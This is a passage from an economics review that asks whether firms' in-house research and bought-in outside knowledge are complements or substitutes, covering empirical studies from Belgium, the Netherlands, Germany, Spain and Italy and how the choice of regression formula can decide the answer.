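Masschelein and Moers measured this trade-off by simulating samples of 300 firms. Each firm tried several random combinations of two practices and kept the one that performed best, so firms that tried more combinations came closer to their best choice. The table shows how often each approach detected a true interaction between two yes-or-no practices.

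| Combinations each firm tried | Adoption approach | Productivity approach |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27% | 54% |
| 4 | 71% | 43% |
| 8 | 95% | 23% |
| 16 | 99% | 10% |

When there was no interaction, both approaches wrongly reported one in about 5% of samples, the rate the tests allow. For practices that varied by degree, the adoption approach stayed close to that rate, but the form of the productivity regression most common in management accounting wrongly reported an interaction in 16% to 48% of samples.

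Masschelein and Moers conclude that the adoption approach is usually the better choice. However, it wrongly found complementarity between two yes-or-no practices up to 33% of the time when nearly two thirds of firms would have done best with both practices even without any interaction. This could matter for research strategy, because 66% of the Belgian innovators in Cassiman and Veugelers' survey both did their own research and bought knowledge from outside. Some of them may have done both because the two are complementary, though.

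The two approaches can also give different results on real data. Cantner and Savin applied both to German firms that did in-house research and bought equipment containing new technology. They took the firms' activities from a 2005 survey and their performance from a 2007 one, so that performance was measured after the choices. The adoption approach indicated complementarity, but the productivity approach found none for any type of innovation or group of industries. Unobserved heterogeneity may have biased the adoption approach's result. The simulations suggest another possible explanation, that the firms chose well and so left too little for the productivity approach to detect.

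### More than two activities

"Buy" combines several activities, and a researcher may want to know whether in-house research complements licences in particular. The answer could depend on what else the firm does. With three activities, make and license are complements only if the inequality holds both for firms that use contract research and for firms that do not. A fourth activity, such as hiring specialists, doubles the number of cases again:

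| Contract research | Hires specialists | Condition for make and license |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Gain from make is at least as large with a licence |
| Yes | No | Same, among firms with contract research |
| No | Yes | Same, among firms that hire |
| Yes | Yes | Same, among firms that do both |

Four activities form six pairs and give 24 inequalities, and the researcher must estimate the payoffs of 16 combinations. With ten activities there would be 11,520 inequalities and 1,024 combinations. This is one reason Cassiman and Veugelers merged their four ways of buying into a single activity.

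A regression with a single interaction term for make and license avoids the problem by assuming that the interaction is the same in all four rows. Its estimates are less noisy but will be biased if the assumption is wrong. Researchers can instead estimate the interaction separately for each row and use a stricter significance threshold to account for the number of tests.

Mohnen and Röller instead tested the four inequalities for each pair jointly, using 5,451 firms in Ireland, Denmark, Germany and Italy. They studied obstacles to innovation (lack of finance, lack of skilled staff, lack of opportunities to cooperate, and regulation) rather than research activities. Their test statistic measures how far the estimates are from satisfying the inequalities. They accepted the hypothesis if the statistic was below 1.642, rejected it if the statistic was above 7.094, and treated anything in between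 as inconclusive.

Mohnen and Röller tested each pair of obstacles for complementarity and for substitution, using two measures of innovation: whether firms innovated at all, and how much innovators sold of their new products. Seven of the 24 tests were inconclusive. Some results also depended on the measure. Lack of finance and lack of opportunities to cooperate were substitutes in their effect on whether firms innovated, but complements in their effect on sales of new products. Accepting that a pair are complements or substitutes is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the tests started from the hypothesis that the inequalities held, which is the practice Cantner and Savin criticise.

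### How the choice of formula can decide the result

Where the data record amounts instead of yes-or-no choices, the researcher must choose a formula that links them to performance. A popular one is the Cobb–Douglas function, P = Amᵅbᵝ, where m is the amount of in-house research and b the amount of outside knowledge. Its cross-partial derivative is

∂²P/∂m∂b = αβP/(mb)

This is positive whenever α and β are both positive, so a study that uses the function and finds that both kinds of knowledge help has assumed complementarity rather than tested it.

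The translog function is more flexible. It makes the logarithm of P depend on the logarithms of m and b, their squares, and their product, which has the coefficient γ. The cross-partial derivative becomes

∂²P/∂m∂b = (P/mb)(e₁e₂ + γ)

Here e₁ is the percentage by which performance rises when in-house research rises by 1%, and e₂ is the same for outside knowledge. The two can now be substitutes, but only if γ is negative and larger in size than e₁e₂. If e₁ is 0.3 and e₂ is 0.2, so that e₁e₂ is 0.06, a γ of −0.04 still leaves them as complements, while a γ of −0.10 makes them substitutes. The sign of γ is therefore not enough to tell which they are. Since e₁ and e₂ vary with the amounts of research and outside knowledge, the two could also change from complements to substitutes, or the reverse, as a firm grows.

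Taking the logarithm of performance can affect the result even when both choices are yes-or-no. Suppose a firm's payoff is 10 if it does neither, 14 if it only does in-house research, 12 if it only buys external knowledge, and 16 if it does both. In-house research adds 4 points whether or not the firm buys. But it adds 40% for a firm that does not buy and 33% for one that does, so a regression on the logarithm of performance would indicate that the two are substitutes.

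Models of patent counts raise a similar difficulty, because they usually multiply effects instead of adding them. If in-house research doubles a firm's expected patents and buying external knowledge triples them, a firm that would expect one patent with neither activity would expect two with research alone, three with buying alone and six with both. In-house research then adds one patent without buying and three with it. The activities are therefore complements in the number of patents, even though the model's interaction coefficient is zero.

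Even the direction can change in a logit model, which estimates the probability of an event such as introducing a new product. Suppose each activity multiplies the odds by four and the interaction coefficient is again zero.

| Chance with neither | With one activity | With both | Complementarity (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 3.9% | 13.9% | 7.1 |
| 50% | 80% | 94% | −16 |

The activities are complements for a firm that is unlikely to innovate but substitutes for one that already has an even chance, because a probability cannot rise above 100%. Researchers therefore have to calculate the effect on the probability itself. This also complicates Mohnen and Röller's results on whether firms innovated, because they tested the coefficients of a similar model, a probit, rather than the probabilities.

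*Testing for production with complementarities* instead works out which sets of input choices and prices are consistent with a profit-maximising firm whose inputs are complements, so researchers can check the hypothesis against a finite set of the firm's decisions. The method still assumes that the firm maximises profit, and it requires prices, which firms may not have for in-house research.

### Treating size as a choice

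Kretschmer, Miravete and Pernías (2012), in *Competitive Pressure and the Adoption of Complementary Innovations*, addressed several of these problems in one model. They studied French car dealers that could adopt two kinds of software, one for managing staff and one for developing applications. The model's profit function allows the two to be complements or substitutes, and it allows any correlation between the unobserved returns to different decisions.

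In the model, a dealer also chooses its sales. Most regressions control for size as if it were fixed, but a firm may grow because it has adopted a technology, or adopt one because it plans to grow. Controlling for size would then remove part of the link between the decisions.

Kretschmer and colleagues studied how dealers responded to a change they had not chosen, a 2002 reform of European Union rules that ended exclusive sales territories and exposed dealers to more competition. The reform raised sales and made dealers more likely to adopt the staff software. Higher sales in turn favoured adoption of the applications software. But the two kinds of software were strong substitutes, so dealers tended to choose one or the other. The share of dealers with staff software rose from 16.0% before the reform to 19.2% after it, while the share with applications software fell from 7.6% to 4.6%.

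The study concerns software, so it is not evidence about research. Applying its method to make and buy would require data on profits and an outside change that affected firms' decisions, with observations from before and after it. A single survey like the Belgian one cannot provide that.

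## What did Cassiman and Veugelers find, and has it held up?

Cassiman and Veugelers took their data from the 1993 round of the Community Innovation Survey, which Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, ran in several countries. The Belgian survey went to a representative sample of 1,335 manufacturing firms, and 714 returned usable replies. Cassiman and Veugelers kept the 445 firms that had been trying to introduce new or improved products or processes, because the others had not answered several questions the study needed. Missing answers then reduced the sample to 269.

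Of these firms, 88% did in-house research and 72% bought outside knowledge. Hiring skilled staff away from other organisations was the most common way to buy (42% of firms), ahead of contract research (37%), licences (33%) and takeovers (16%). In the November 2003 version of the paper, Cassiman and Veugelers report the share of 1992 sales that came from new or substantially improved products the firms had introduced since 1990.

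| Group | Firms | Average share of sales from new products |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 178 (66%) | 20.5% |
| Make only | 59 (22%) | 13.5% |
| Buy only | 16 (6%) | 9.7% |
| Neither | 16 (6%) | 14.9% |

Firms doing both were about 7 points ahead of the rest. The test for complementarity gives 20.5 − 9.7 − 13.5 + 14.9 = 12.2 points, with a p-value of 0.052, so a gap this large would occur by chance in about 5% of samples if make and buy were independent.

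Cassiman and Veugelers then repeated the test with regressions that controlled for the firm's size, industry, exports, spending on innovation, and complaints about a lack of technological or market opportunities. The estimates in this table follow from the coefficients they report.

| Version of the test | Estimated complementarity (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Raw averages | 12.2 | 0.052 |
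| With controls | 12.8 | 0.018 |
| Also correcting for the exclusion of firms that did not innovate | 12.7 | 0.041 |
| Allowing for the 43 firms with no sales from new products (Tobit) | 21.8 | 0.009 |
| With controls for basic research and legal and strategic protection | 13.9 | 0.012 |
| Two-step, predicting the combination | 4.2 | Not significant |
| Two-step, predicting each activity | −17.8 | Not significant |

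The Tobit estimate is not comparable with the others, because it refers to a hypothetical share of sales that can fall below zero.

The controls hardly change the estimate, but the p-value falls from 0.052 to 0.018. Much of the drop comes from how the two tests treat the spread of performance within each group. The test on the raw averages assumes the spread is the same in all four groups. The regression lets it differ, and it was smaller in the two groups of 16 firms than among firms doing both. Letting the spread differ in the first test too would lower its p-value to about 0.03. Sixteen firms are few for measuring a spread, so it is better not to make much of whether the p-value is above or below 5%.

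The two-step versions rely on predictions of each firm's choices, which were right for only 61% of firms in one version and 56% in the other. Both versions correctly identified only 7 of the 16 firms that only bought external knowledge. The resulting estimates have standard errors of roughly 24 and 60 points, so they fit strong complementarity and strong substitution about equally well. They don't count against the hypothesis, but they also don't rule out that well-managed firms both combined the two activities and sold more new products. All the answers also come from one questionnaire. A firm whose new products were selling well may have spent some of the money on licences, in which case success led to buying rather than the reverse.

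### How much depends on 32 firms

Among the 237 firms with in-house research, those that also bought knowledge did 7.0 points better than those that did not, a reasonably solid result with a standard error of about 2.6 points. Among the 32 firms without in-house research, buyers did 5.2 points worse, with a standard error of about 5.7 points. The effect of buying without in-house research could therefore be anywhere from a loss of 17 points to a gain of 6, and a gain of 7, the same as for firms with in-house research, would have meant no complementarity.

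The 16 firms doing neither activity made a larger average share of their sales from new products than firms that only did their own research, and firms that only bought technology had the lowest average. This is more likely because the firms doing neither had other sources of ideas than because research or buying technology reduces sales of new products. Cassiman and Veugelers note that 10 of the 16 had bought equipment or picked up knowledge informally, neither of which counted as buying technology, and that some may still have been benefiting from work they did before 1990. The group is also so small that replacing an average firm with one that made all its sales from new products would raise the group's average by more than 5 percentage points.

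The test passes partly because the average for these firms is high. If their average had been 9.7%, the same as for firms that only bought, the estimate would have been 7.0 points instead of 12.2. With an average of 2.7%, the estimate would have been zero.

Leaving out firms that did not innovate probably raised this figure too. Cassiman and Veugelers had enough data on 169 such firms to use them in their correction for this problem. If all 169 did neither activity and sold no new products, including them would lower the average for "neither" from 14.9% to 1.3%, and the estimate would drop to −1.4 points, which would indicate very slight substitution.

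This assumption probably goes too far the other way. Many of those firms may have had no interest in new products, so they are a poor guide to what an innovative firm would sell if it gave up both activities. For their correction, Cassiman and Veugelers used a firm's characteristics to estimate how likely it was to innovate, and their result stayed almost the same. Still, the answer depends heavily on which firms without research or purchases are used as the comparison, and the survey has little information about any of them.

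### Why did most firms do both?

Cassiman and Veugelers also looked at which firms combined in-house research with buying knowledge. The two had a correlation of 0.18, mostly because of contract research, which had a correlation of 0.21 with in-house research. The correlations for licences (0.09), hiring (0.08) and takeovers (−0.02) are too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size. The performance test merged all four ways of buying knowledge, so it cannot show whether licences, for example, complement a firm's own research.

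In a bivariate probit, the unexplained correlation between the decisions to do in-house research and to source knowledge externally was 0.31 after controlling for size, innovation spending and whether the industry was low-tech. Adding six more characteristics reduced it to 0.12. One of these, reliance on basic research, was especially important. Cassiman and Veugelers measured it by how much a firm valued universities and research institutes as sources of information, relative to suppliers and customers. A 10% increase in this measure raised the likelihood of doing both by 2.7%.

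Cassiman and Veugelers write that the remaining correlation disappears. However, the estimate of 0.12 has a standard error of 0.16, so the true figure could easily still be 0.31. Even if the correlation did disappear, that would not clearly support complementarity. Firms that deal with universities may have separate reasons to run a laboratory and to buy technology, and would then tend to do both even if neither activity made the other more valuable. If the two activities are complements, some correlation should remain, because any unrecorded advantage in one would also encourage the other.

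Veugelers and Cassiman came closer to this reading in an earlier version, *Complementarity in the Innovation Strategy* (2002), which also covered cooperation. They attributed the "perceived complementarity" to shared drivers, including greater reliance on basic research and the ability to protect intellectual property.

The measure's name can also be misleading. The measure records where a firm gets its information, and a firm can rely on universities without doing basic research itself.

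The exclusion test gave some support to complementarity. Firms with better strategic protection, such as secrecy, were much more likely to do in-house research and somewhat more likely to buy outside knowledge, though the effect on buying was significant only at the 10% level.

In 2003, Cassiman and Veugelers called their results "not conclusive" and asked readers to interpret them cautiously. In the published 2006 article, they were firmer in calling in-house research and external knowledge sourcing complements, and they identified reliance on basic research as one influence on how complementary the two are.

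### Following Dutch firms over time

The Belgian survey records each firm once, and only whether it did each activity. *Internal and external R&D* (Lokshin, Belderbos and Carree, 2006) uses data on how much 304 Dutch manufacturers spent on R&D in every year from 1996 to 2001. Because the data follow the same firms over time, the analysis can remove constant differences between them. It measures performance by value added per employee, which is roughly a firm's sales minus the cost of materials and services, divided by its number of staff. The study counts only contract research as outside research, so it doesn't cover licences, takeovers or hiring.

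Their model relates the logarithm of productivity to the previous year's research spending through the expression

aI + bE + cI² + dE² + gIE

I is in-house research and E is contract research, both as shares of value added. The squared terms allow the return to each kind of research to fall as the firm does more of it, and g measures how each affects the return to the other. Because the model uses the logarithm of productivity, a positive g implies complementarity in productivity itself wherever doing more of either kind of research raises productivity.

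Lokshin and colleagues estimated g with two GMM methods and two maximum-likelihood methods. Only the GMM methods allow for the possibility that a good year leads a firm to spend more on research afterwards, which they do by using the firm's earlier figures as instruments.

| Method | g without squared terms | g with squared terms |
|---|---|---|
| Difference GMM | 0.14 (not significant) | 2.00 (significant at 10%) |
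| System GMM | 0.06 (not significant) | 2.58 (significant at 1%) |
| Maximum likelihood, fixed effects | 0.00 (not significant) | 0.86 (not significant) |
| Maximum likelihood, random effects | 0.06 (not significant) | 1.67 (significant at 1%) |

Complementarity thus appears only when the model includes the squared terms. Lokshin and colleagues had a good reason to include them. If firms that spend heavily on in-house research also tend to spend heavily on contracts, and the return to each falls as spending grows, these firms will be less productive than a straight-line model predicts. Without squared terms, this shortfall lowers the estimated effect of combining the two and so hides any complementarity. The squared terms were mostly significant and negative, as they should be if returns fall with spending.

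The result is less robust than it looks, though. A standard test rejected the random-effects version in favour of the fixed-effects one, and with fixed effects g is not significant. The remaining support comes from the two GMM estimates, one of which is significant only at the 10% level. The squared terms are also substantially correlated with the original ones, which makes all the coefficients harder to estimate.

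The system GMM estimates imply that raising contract research from 2% to 3% of value added would lower a firm's productivity the following year by about 0.05% if the firm did no in-house research. It would raise productivity by 0.2% if the firm spent 10% of value added on in-house research, and by 0.5% if it spent 20%. About three quarters of any change would carry over into the year after that. Lokshin and colleagues conclude that contract research raises productivity only when a firm does enough research of its own. About 80% of the firms spent no more than 10% of value added on either in-house or contract research, so the estimate for firms spending 20% is based on few firms.

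In the published version, Lokshin and colleagues add that productivity grows when outside research makes up a larger share of the total. That share was small, averaging between 10% and 15% depending on how research-intensive the firms were. A firm starting from such a low share can gain by buying more research, but this doesn't mean it should close its laboratory.

The Dutch study supports the Belgian study's main finding, using better data and a different measure of performance. Changes within a firm could still bias its results, as in any panel study. The panel also includes only firms with data for all six years, so it leaves out any that closed during that period.

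### Does the kind of outside knowledge matter?

Schmiedeberg (2008), in *Complementarities of innovation activities*, used German data from a later Community Innovation Survey and separated contract research from cooperation. Schmiedeberg found that in-house research and cooperation were complements, but doubted that in-house and contract research were, having found that combining them had no effect on either the chance of obtaining a patent or sales of new products.

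This difference makes sense, because a firm's researchers can contribute more to a joint project, and learn more from it, than when the firm commissions the work. But Lokshin and colleagues found complementarity for commissioned research. The results may differ because of how performance was measured, since a contract might help a firm cut costs or improve a production process without giving it a patent or a new product to sell.

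By contrast, *Complementarity of internal and external R&D*, a study of German manufacturers in 2001, 2005 and 2009, finds significant complementarity between in-house and outside research for new products but only limited complementarity for new processes. So the measure of performance clearly matters, but it does not explain why Schmiedeberg's result differs from the Dutch one.

The German study by Cantner and Savin, which found complementarity in firms' choices but not in their performance, differs more from the original study. It covered service firms as well as manufacturers, and it counted only equipment purchases as external knowledge sourcing. Cantner and Savin chose equipment because firms in their sample spent 1.9% of sales on it, compared with about 0.5% on contract research and other outside knowledge combined. A machine comes with much of the supplier's knowledge built in, so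 a firm may need less research of its own to benefit from it.

The definition of "buy" may not be the whole explanation, because Cassiman and Veugelers say that adding equipment to it did not affect their results. Cantner and Savin also kept firms that did not innovate in their sample. About 27% of their firms did neither activity, compared with 6% of the Belgian sample. Non-innovators lower the average for "neither", which makes complementarity harder to find, as in the hypothetical calculation for Belgium. However, the German sample also has a small group, since only about 8% of its firms did in-house research without buying equipment.

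Results can also differ between countries. *Complementarities in innovation networking* compares manufacturing plants in Germany and the United Kingdom that used outside contacts at different stages of developing a product. In Germany, using these contacts at one stage tended to make them more valuable at other stages, but in the UK it mostly made them less valuable. The comparison covers only outside contacts, so it does not test the value of in-house research, but it is a reason to be cautious about applying a Belgian or Dutch result elsewhere.

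### Newer studies

Lopes Bento and colleagues (2023), in *Research versus development external knowledge and firm innovation*, followed Spanish firms over time and separated research from development in the firms' in-house R&D. Firms gained less from outside knowledge as research made up a larger share of their in-house R&D.

The Spanish result need not contradict the Belgian finding that firms relying more on basic research tend to combine the two activities, because the studies measure different things. The Belgian study measures how much a firm values information from universities, and the Spanish one measures how a firm divides its own R&D. A firm could value university information highly and still spend nearly all its R&D budget on development. The Spanish result also fits the insulin case, in which Lilly's main contribution to Genentech's discovery was development. If it holds more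 widely, a firm that wants to use outside discoveries may need developers and engineers more than it needs scientists working on discoveries of their own.

Piekkola (2025), in *R&D effort and knowledge sourcing*, analysed a 2020–2021 survey of about 1,790 firms in seven European countries. In-house research was associated with faster productivity growth only in firms that earned a large share of sales from significantly improved products. Outside research was associated with higher productivity but not with faster growth. Piekkola concludes that in-house and outside research are not always complementary in firms whose innovations have little business value.

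The regressions do not test that conclusion. They let the effect of in-house research vary with the business value of a firm's innovations, but not with the amount of outside research it buys. The productivity regression is also nearly Cobb–Douglas in form, so it largely assumes complementarity. The study is therefore better evidence on when in-house research is worthwhile than on whether it makes outside research worthwhile.

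### How often do studies find complementarity?

The evidence before 2006 was evenly split. Lokshin and colleagues list eight earlier studies, including the Belgian one, and four point to complementarity and four to substitution. Most relied on firms' choices rather than their performance, and the studies cover settings as different as Indian manufacturing and American electronics.

| Country | Study | Data | Method | Verdict |
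|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Cassiman and Veugelers | 269 innovating manufacturers, 1993 survey | Choices and performance | Complements, but unconfirmed after correcting for hidden differences |
| Netherlands | Lokshin and colleagues | 304 manufacturers, 1996–2001 | Performance, panel | Complements if returns to each can fall |
| Germany | Schmiedeberg | Manufacturers, one survey | Choices and performance | Complements for cooperation, doubtful for contracts |
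| Germany | *Complementarity of internal and external R&D* | Manufacturers, 2001, 2005 and 2009 | Performance | Complements for products, limited for processes |
| Germany | Cantner and Savin | 786 firms, 2005 and 2007 surveys | Choices and performance | Complements in choices, not in performance (equipment) |
| Spain | Lopes Bento and colleagues | Firms followed over time | Panel | Outside knowledge helps less as the research share of R&D rises |
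| Seven European countries | Piekkola | About 1,790 firms, 2020–2021 | Performance | No direct test |

Five of these studies tested directly whether in-house research and some form of outside knowledge are complements in their effect on performance. Four found that they are, for at least one kind of knowledge or innovation, and the exception concerned equipment. That is a better record than the even split before 2006, but it is not a reliable estimate of how often firms would benefit. A study that tests several kinds of knowledge or innovation has several chances to find complementarity. Three of the five also used German data from overlapping years, so some firms may appear in more than one study.

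## When does outside technology replace in-house research?

Even if in-house research and outside knowledge are complements on average, one may replace the other at some firms. Economists treated making and buying technology as alternatives long before they tested whether the two were complements. Their reasons include the cost of contracts, limited budgets, overlapping knowledge and leakage to rivals.

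### Why one might replace the other

Transaction-cost economics, which Oliver Williamson did most to develop, compares the cost of organising work inside a firm with the cost of contracting for it. Research is hard to contract for because nobody can specify beforehand what it will find, so the two sides may have to renegotiate as the work proceeds. By then the supplier may know things about the project that a competitor would take years to learn, and can demand better terms. A firm should do the research itself when contracting costs are high and buy it when they are low.

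Gary Pisano's 1990 study of biotechnology projects tested this theory and found that drug companies were more likely to keep a project in-house when few outside companies could have done the work. This fits the theory, because a buyer with few alternatives is in a weak bargaining position. But the theory concerns single projects, which a company either keeps or contracts out, so at this level make and buy are substitutes almost by definition. A company's in-house projects might still make the ones it contracts out more valuable, but data on who did each project can't show whether they do.

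In-house research and outside technology also compete when they share a fixed budget, even if they are complements. If a company has $10 million to spend on both, a $2 million licence leaves $8 million for its laboratory.

Overlap is a more direct reason for substitution. Suppose that 100 findings would be useful to a firm. Its laboratory makes a fraction p of them, and a fraction q is available outside, with no connection between which findings fall into each group. A firm that uses both sources then has

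100(p + q − pq)

findings. The last term is the overlap, which the firm pays for twice. The cross-partial derivative is −100, so the two sources are substitutes whatever the size of the laboratory.

This assumes that any firm can use everything it finds outside. If a firm whose laboratory makes a fraction p of the findings can understand only the same fraction of the outside ones, outside knowledge adds 100qp(1 − p) findings. The table compares the two cases when q is one half.

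| Findings the laboratory makes | Added from outside if the firm can use everything | Added from outside if use depends on the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 20 | 40 | 8 |
| 50 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 80 | 10 | 8 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, in-house and outside research are complements until the laboratory makes half of the findings, because a better laboratory helps the firm understand more. Beyond that point they are substitutes, because the firm already has most of what it could learn. Two studies, one of firms that do little research and one of firms that do a lot, could therefore reach opposite conclusions and both be correct.

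Leakage, like overlap, makes outside technology and in-house research closer substitutes, because outside contact becomes riskier as a firm's own research becomes more valuable. A university partner may guess from a firm's questions which problem it is close to solving, and a supplier may also work for the firm's rivals. A firm with an important unpatented result could lose its lead this way, while a firm that does no research has little to give away.

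### What a threshold means

Some studies find that outside knowledge helps only firms with enough research of their own. In the simplest version, the return to buying is

b + cM

where M is the amount of in-house research and b and c are constants. A firm with no research gets b, and each unit of in-house research adds c. If b = −0.2 and c = 0.1, buying loses 0.2 at M = 0, breaks even at M = 2 and gains 0.2 at M = 4. Buying pays only above M = 2, or more generally above −b/c.

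Make and buy are complements both below and above this threshold, because c is positive. Raising M from 0 to 1 cuts the loss from buying by 0.1, which helps the firm as much as raising M from 3 to 4. The Dutch result is a threshold of this kind, since Lokshin and colleagues found that contract research benefited firms only if they did enough research in-house.

Overlap and leakage reduce c. If each unit of in-house research adds 0.1 through learning but takes away 0.15 through overlap and leakage, c is −0.05, and in-house research and outside technology are substitutes. With b = 0.2, buying outside technology would then be worthwhile only for firms with M below 4.

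In-house research and bought technology can switch from substitutes to complements only if the effect of in-house research, M, on the return to buying changes with M. For example, if the return to buying is b + cM + dM², it changes with M at the rate c + 2dM. If c is negative and d is positive, the two are substitutes when M is below −c/(2d) and complements when M is above it.

### Drug companies with smaller and larger research budgets

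Hagedoorn and Wang (2012), in *Is there complementarity or substitutability between internal and external R&D strategies?*, followed 83 drug companies from 1986 to 2000, all of which had existed before biotechnology emerged in the mid-1970s. They reported that in-house and outside R&D were substitutes for companies that spent little on in-house R&D and complements for those that spent a lot.

The working-paper version, Hagedoorn and Wang (2010), measures performance by the number of biotechnology patents a company applied for in a year and later obtained, which averaged 7.6. Outside R&D is a yes-or-no variable that equals one if the company had formed a research alliance with a biotechnology start-up, or bought one for its research, in the previous year.

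In-house R&D and outside technology were significantly substitutes when a company spent less than $886 million a year on in-house R&D, in 2000 dollars, and significantly complements when it spent between $1,364 million and $2,689 million. The result was unclear between those ranges. The companies in the sample were very large, but their average spending was $492 million, so most were in the range where the two were substitutes, and relatively few observations can have been in the range where they were complements.

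The coefficients also imply how many more or fewer patents a company obtained if it used outside R&D, compared with an otherwise similar company that didn't.

| In-house R&D a year | Difference in patents with outside R&D |
|---|---|
| Close to zero | +29% |
| $492 million (average) | −9% |
| $1,073 million | −22% |
| $2,000 million | +14% |
| $2,500 million | +90% |

Outside R&D was associated with a gain for the smallest laboratories, a loss for those between about $320 million and $1,830 million, and a gain again for larger ones. In the simple threshold pattern, by contrast, firms with no in-house research lose the most from buying outside R&D.

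This result also fits poorly with one of Hagedoorn and Wang's explanations, that companies with little research lack the absorptive capacity to choose and use outside technology. If that were the main reason, the companies with the smallest laboratories should have gained least. Limited resources, which they also mention, may explain the result better. A middle-sized laboratory might have to take researchers off its own projects to work with a partner, while a very small one has few projects to disrupt and a very large one has people to spare. This is only a guess, because the study has no data on how researchers spent their time.

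The U shape is more certain than the negative effect in the middle of it. Hagedoorn and Wang also used a second method, which accounts for each company's stock of earlier patents. It produced the same U shape, but the effect of outside R&D only fell to about zero, near $970 million, and never became negative. The main estimates also show the pattern when differences are measured in numbers of patents rather than percentages, though the switch to complements then comes at about $1,240 million instead of $1,073 million.

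There are other reasons to be careful about the exact figures. The formula makes the interaction linear, so the estimate for the biggest spenders partly reflects the trend among smaller ones. More than half of the companies were diversified, mostly chemical groups, and the study compares all their R&D with their biotechnology patents alone. Such a group could have a large research budget but few people who understood biotechnology. Finally, the study's fixed-effects model still gives estimates for permanent characteristics, such as whether a company is European, so it cannot have removed every constant difference between companies.

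A similar switch appears outside this group of drug companies. *The interaction between external and internal knowledge sources*, a study of 1,266 firms over five years, reports that combining outside sources with greater absorptive capacity reduced innovation up to a certain level and increased it beyond that. The pattern is less likely to be an accident because two studies found it, but neither explains why it is the reverse of what overlap and absorptive capacity together would produce.

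### How much of the budget should go outside?

Berchicci (2013), in *Towards an open R&D system*, examined the share of a firm's R&D that was external. Firms with a larger external share innovated more up to a point, beyond which a larger share was associated with worse performance. This "substitution effect" was stronger in firms with more R&D capacity.

*Why external R&D collaboration is not always good for business* (Berchicci, 2014), a summary for managers, uses data on roughly 2,500 research-intensive Italian manufacturers from surveys in 2001 and 2004. It measures performance by the share of sales from new and improved products. Firms that knew little about a subject performed best when about a third of their R&D came from outside, while firms that knew more performed best at 23%.

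These figures don't show that in-house and outside research are substitutes in the sense of the four-payoff test. With a fixed budget, raising the outside share means cutting the laboratory, and a firm that sends everything outside has nothing left to combine with what it buys. Suppose a firm's results are proportional to

M^(2/3) × E^(1/3)

where M is spending in-house and E is spending outside. This is a Cobb–Douglas function, so the two are complements at every level, yet the best outside share is exactly one third. If the two were perfectly interchangeable and only the total mattered, the share would make no difference and there would be no peak at all.

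The lower peak for more capable firms is just as ambiguous. Changing the exponents to 0.77 and 0.23 moves the best outside share to 23%, but in-house and outside spending remain complements. A better laboratory would have this effect if it raised the return to in-house spending more than the return to outside spending. Berchicci seems to mean something similar, since the paper concludes that opening up further has a higher opportunity cost for firms with superior technological knowledge. That cost is still the relevant one for a manager dividing a fixed budget.

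Berchicci suggests several reasons for the decline. Firms that are already ahead have less to learn from others, finding and managing partners takes time and money, and a firm that looks outward too much may weaken contact among its own staff. More sophisticated laboratories are also better at judging partners and using their ideas, so they need fewer partners. This last reason is a form of complementarity, and it resembles the argument that better screening leads a drug company to sign fewer but more valuable deals.

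Aronica, Fazio and colleagues (2025) used Italian surveys from 2014, 2018 and 2020 to study firms with complex innovation strategies. Their results suggest that every source of knowledge made such a strategy more likely up to a point, after which the benefit declined (an inverted U-shaped curve). Knowledge built into machinery, equipment and software had a significant effect, but R&D bought from outside produced no significant spillovers.

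### Firms that do research and firms that only do development

The clearest evidence of substitution comes from Spain. Lopes Bento and Markus Simeth used an annual survey covering 4,469 firms that did R&D and had at least ten employees, with 18,736 observations from 2010 to 2015. The survey asked how each firm split its R&D budget between research, meaning work to acquire new knowledge, and development, which uses existing knowledge to make or improve products. On average, research received 39% of the budget.

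The survey also asked firms which of seven kinds of outside source mattered to their innovation: universities, public research institutes, suppliers, users, competitors, technology centres, and private laboratories or consultants. Lopes Bento and Simeth counted the sources that each firm rated as being of at least medium importance, and the average was just over three. A source counted even if the firm had no contract with it, so the measure mainly captures informal search.

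Their model predicts the following shares of sales from products introduced in the latest three years, holding other characteristics constant, including total R&D relative to sales.

| Outside sources | No research | 25% of R&D is research | 80% of R&D is research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2% | 12.5% | 19.7% |
| 3 | 21.3% | 22.6% | 25.3% |
| 5 | 27.1% | 27.0% | 26.8% |
| 7 | 31.0% | 29.6% | 26.5% |

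Applying the four-payoff test to the corners of this table gives 26.5 − 31.0 − 19.7 + 9.2 = −15 points, which indicates strong substitution. A high research share adds 10.5 points for a firm with no outside sources. With about five sources it makes no difference, and with seven the firm does better with development alone.

In Lopes Bento and Simeth's summary, firms without research gained almost three times as much from outside knowledge. That ratio compares them with firms that devote 80% of their R&D to research. Around the average number of sources, one more source adds 3.1 points for a firm with no research and 1.1 points for a firm at 80%. The median firm, which spends a quarter of its R&D on research, gains 2.5 points, modestly less than a firm with none.

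Firms with no research used 2.75 sources on average, while those devoting between a quarter and a half of their R&D to research used 3.91. The number fell again only at higher research shares. Under the adoption approach, which relies on firms' choices, research and outside search would look like complements over much of the range, although the performance data indicate substitution.

The proposed explanation has two parts, overlap and leakage, which Lopes Bento and Simeth call "crowding out" and "spillovers". A firm that does research is closer to the frontier of its field, so it may have to consult more sources before it finds something it doesn't know. Its results are also easier for others to use. A finding about why a material fails could help firms in many markets and may not be patentable, whereas an improvement to one product is less useful elsewhere.

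If leakage matters, patents should reduce the problem. The authors divided industries by how commonly firms used patents. In-house research greatly reduced the gain from outside sources in industries with little patenting, but had no significant effect in those with a lot of it. The difference between the two groups was significant. When the authors instead divided firms by whether each one used patents, they found no such difference. They take this to mean that patenting in the industry matters more than a firm's own choice to use patents.

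This evidence is weaker than the main result. When research is measured by the amount spent instead of its share, the printed results show the opposite pattern, with substitution in patent-heavy industries and none in the others. Two columns may be mislabeled, since the text describes the results as unchanged and the other coefficients have also switched columns. Patent-heavy industries also differ from others in many ways besides leakage.

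The main result holds up better. The interaction remains negative when the authors measure performance a year after the firm's choices, or measure it by new patents or by whether the firm introduced any new product. It also remains negative when they compare each firm only with itself, though it is about a third smaller than in the equivalent model without that restriction. In that comparison, outside sources no longer have a significant benefit of their own. Firms rarely changed their research share or their sources much, so the comparison rests on little variation.

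Lopes Bento and Simeth warn against reading any of this as cause and effect, because the firms themselves chose how much research to do and how widely to search. For example, a firm whose research has stalled might look for help from every kind of source. It would then have a high research share, many sources and few new products, even if the sources were helping.

### Why more in-house research helps in some studies and hurts in others

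The studies disagree partly because "more in-house research" and "outside knowledge" mean different things in each.

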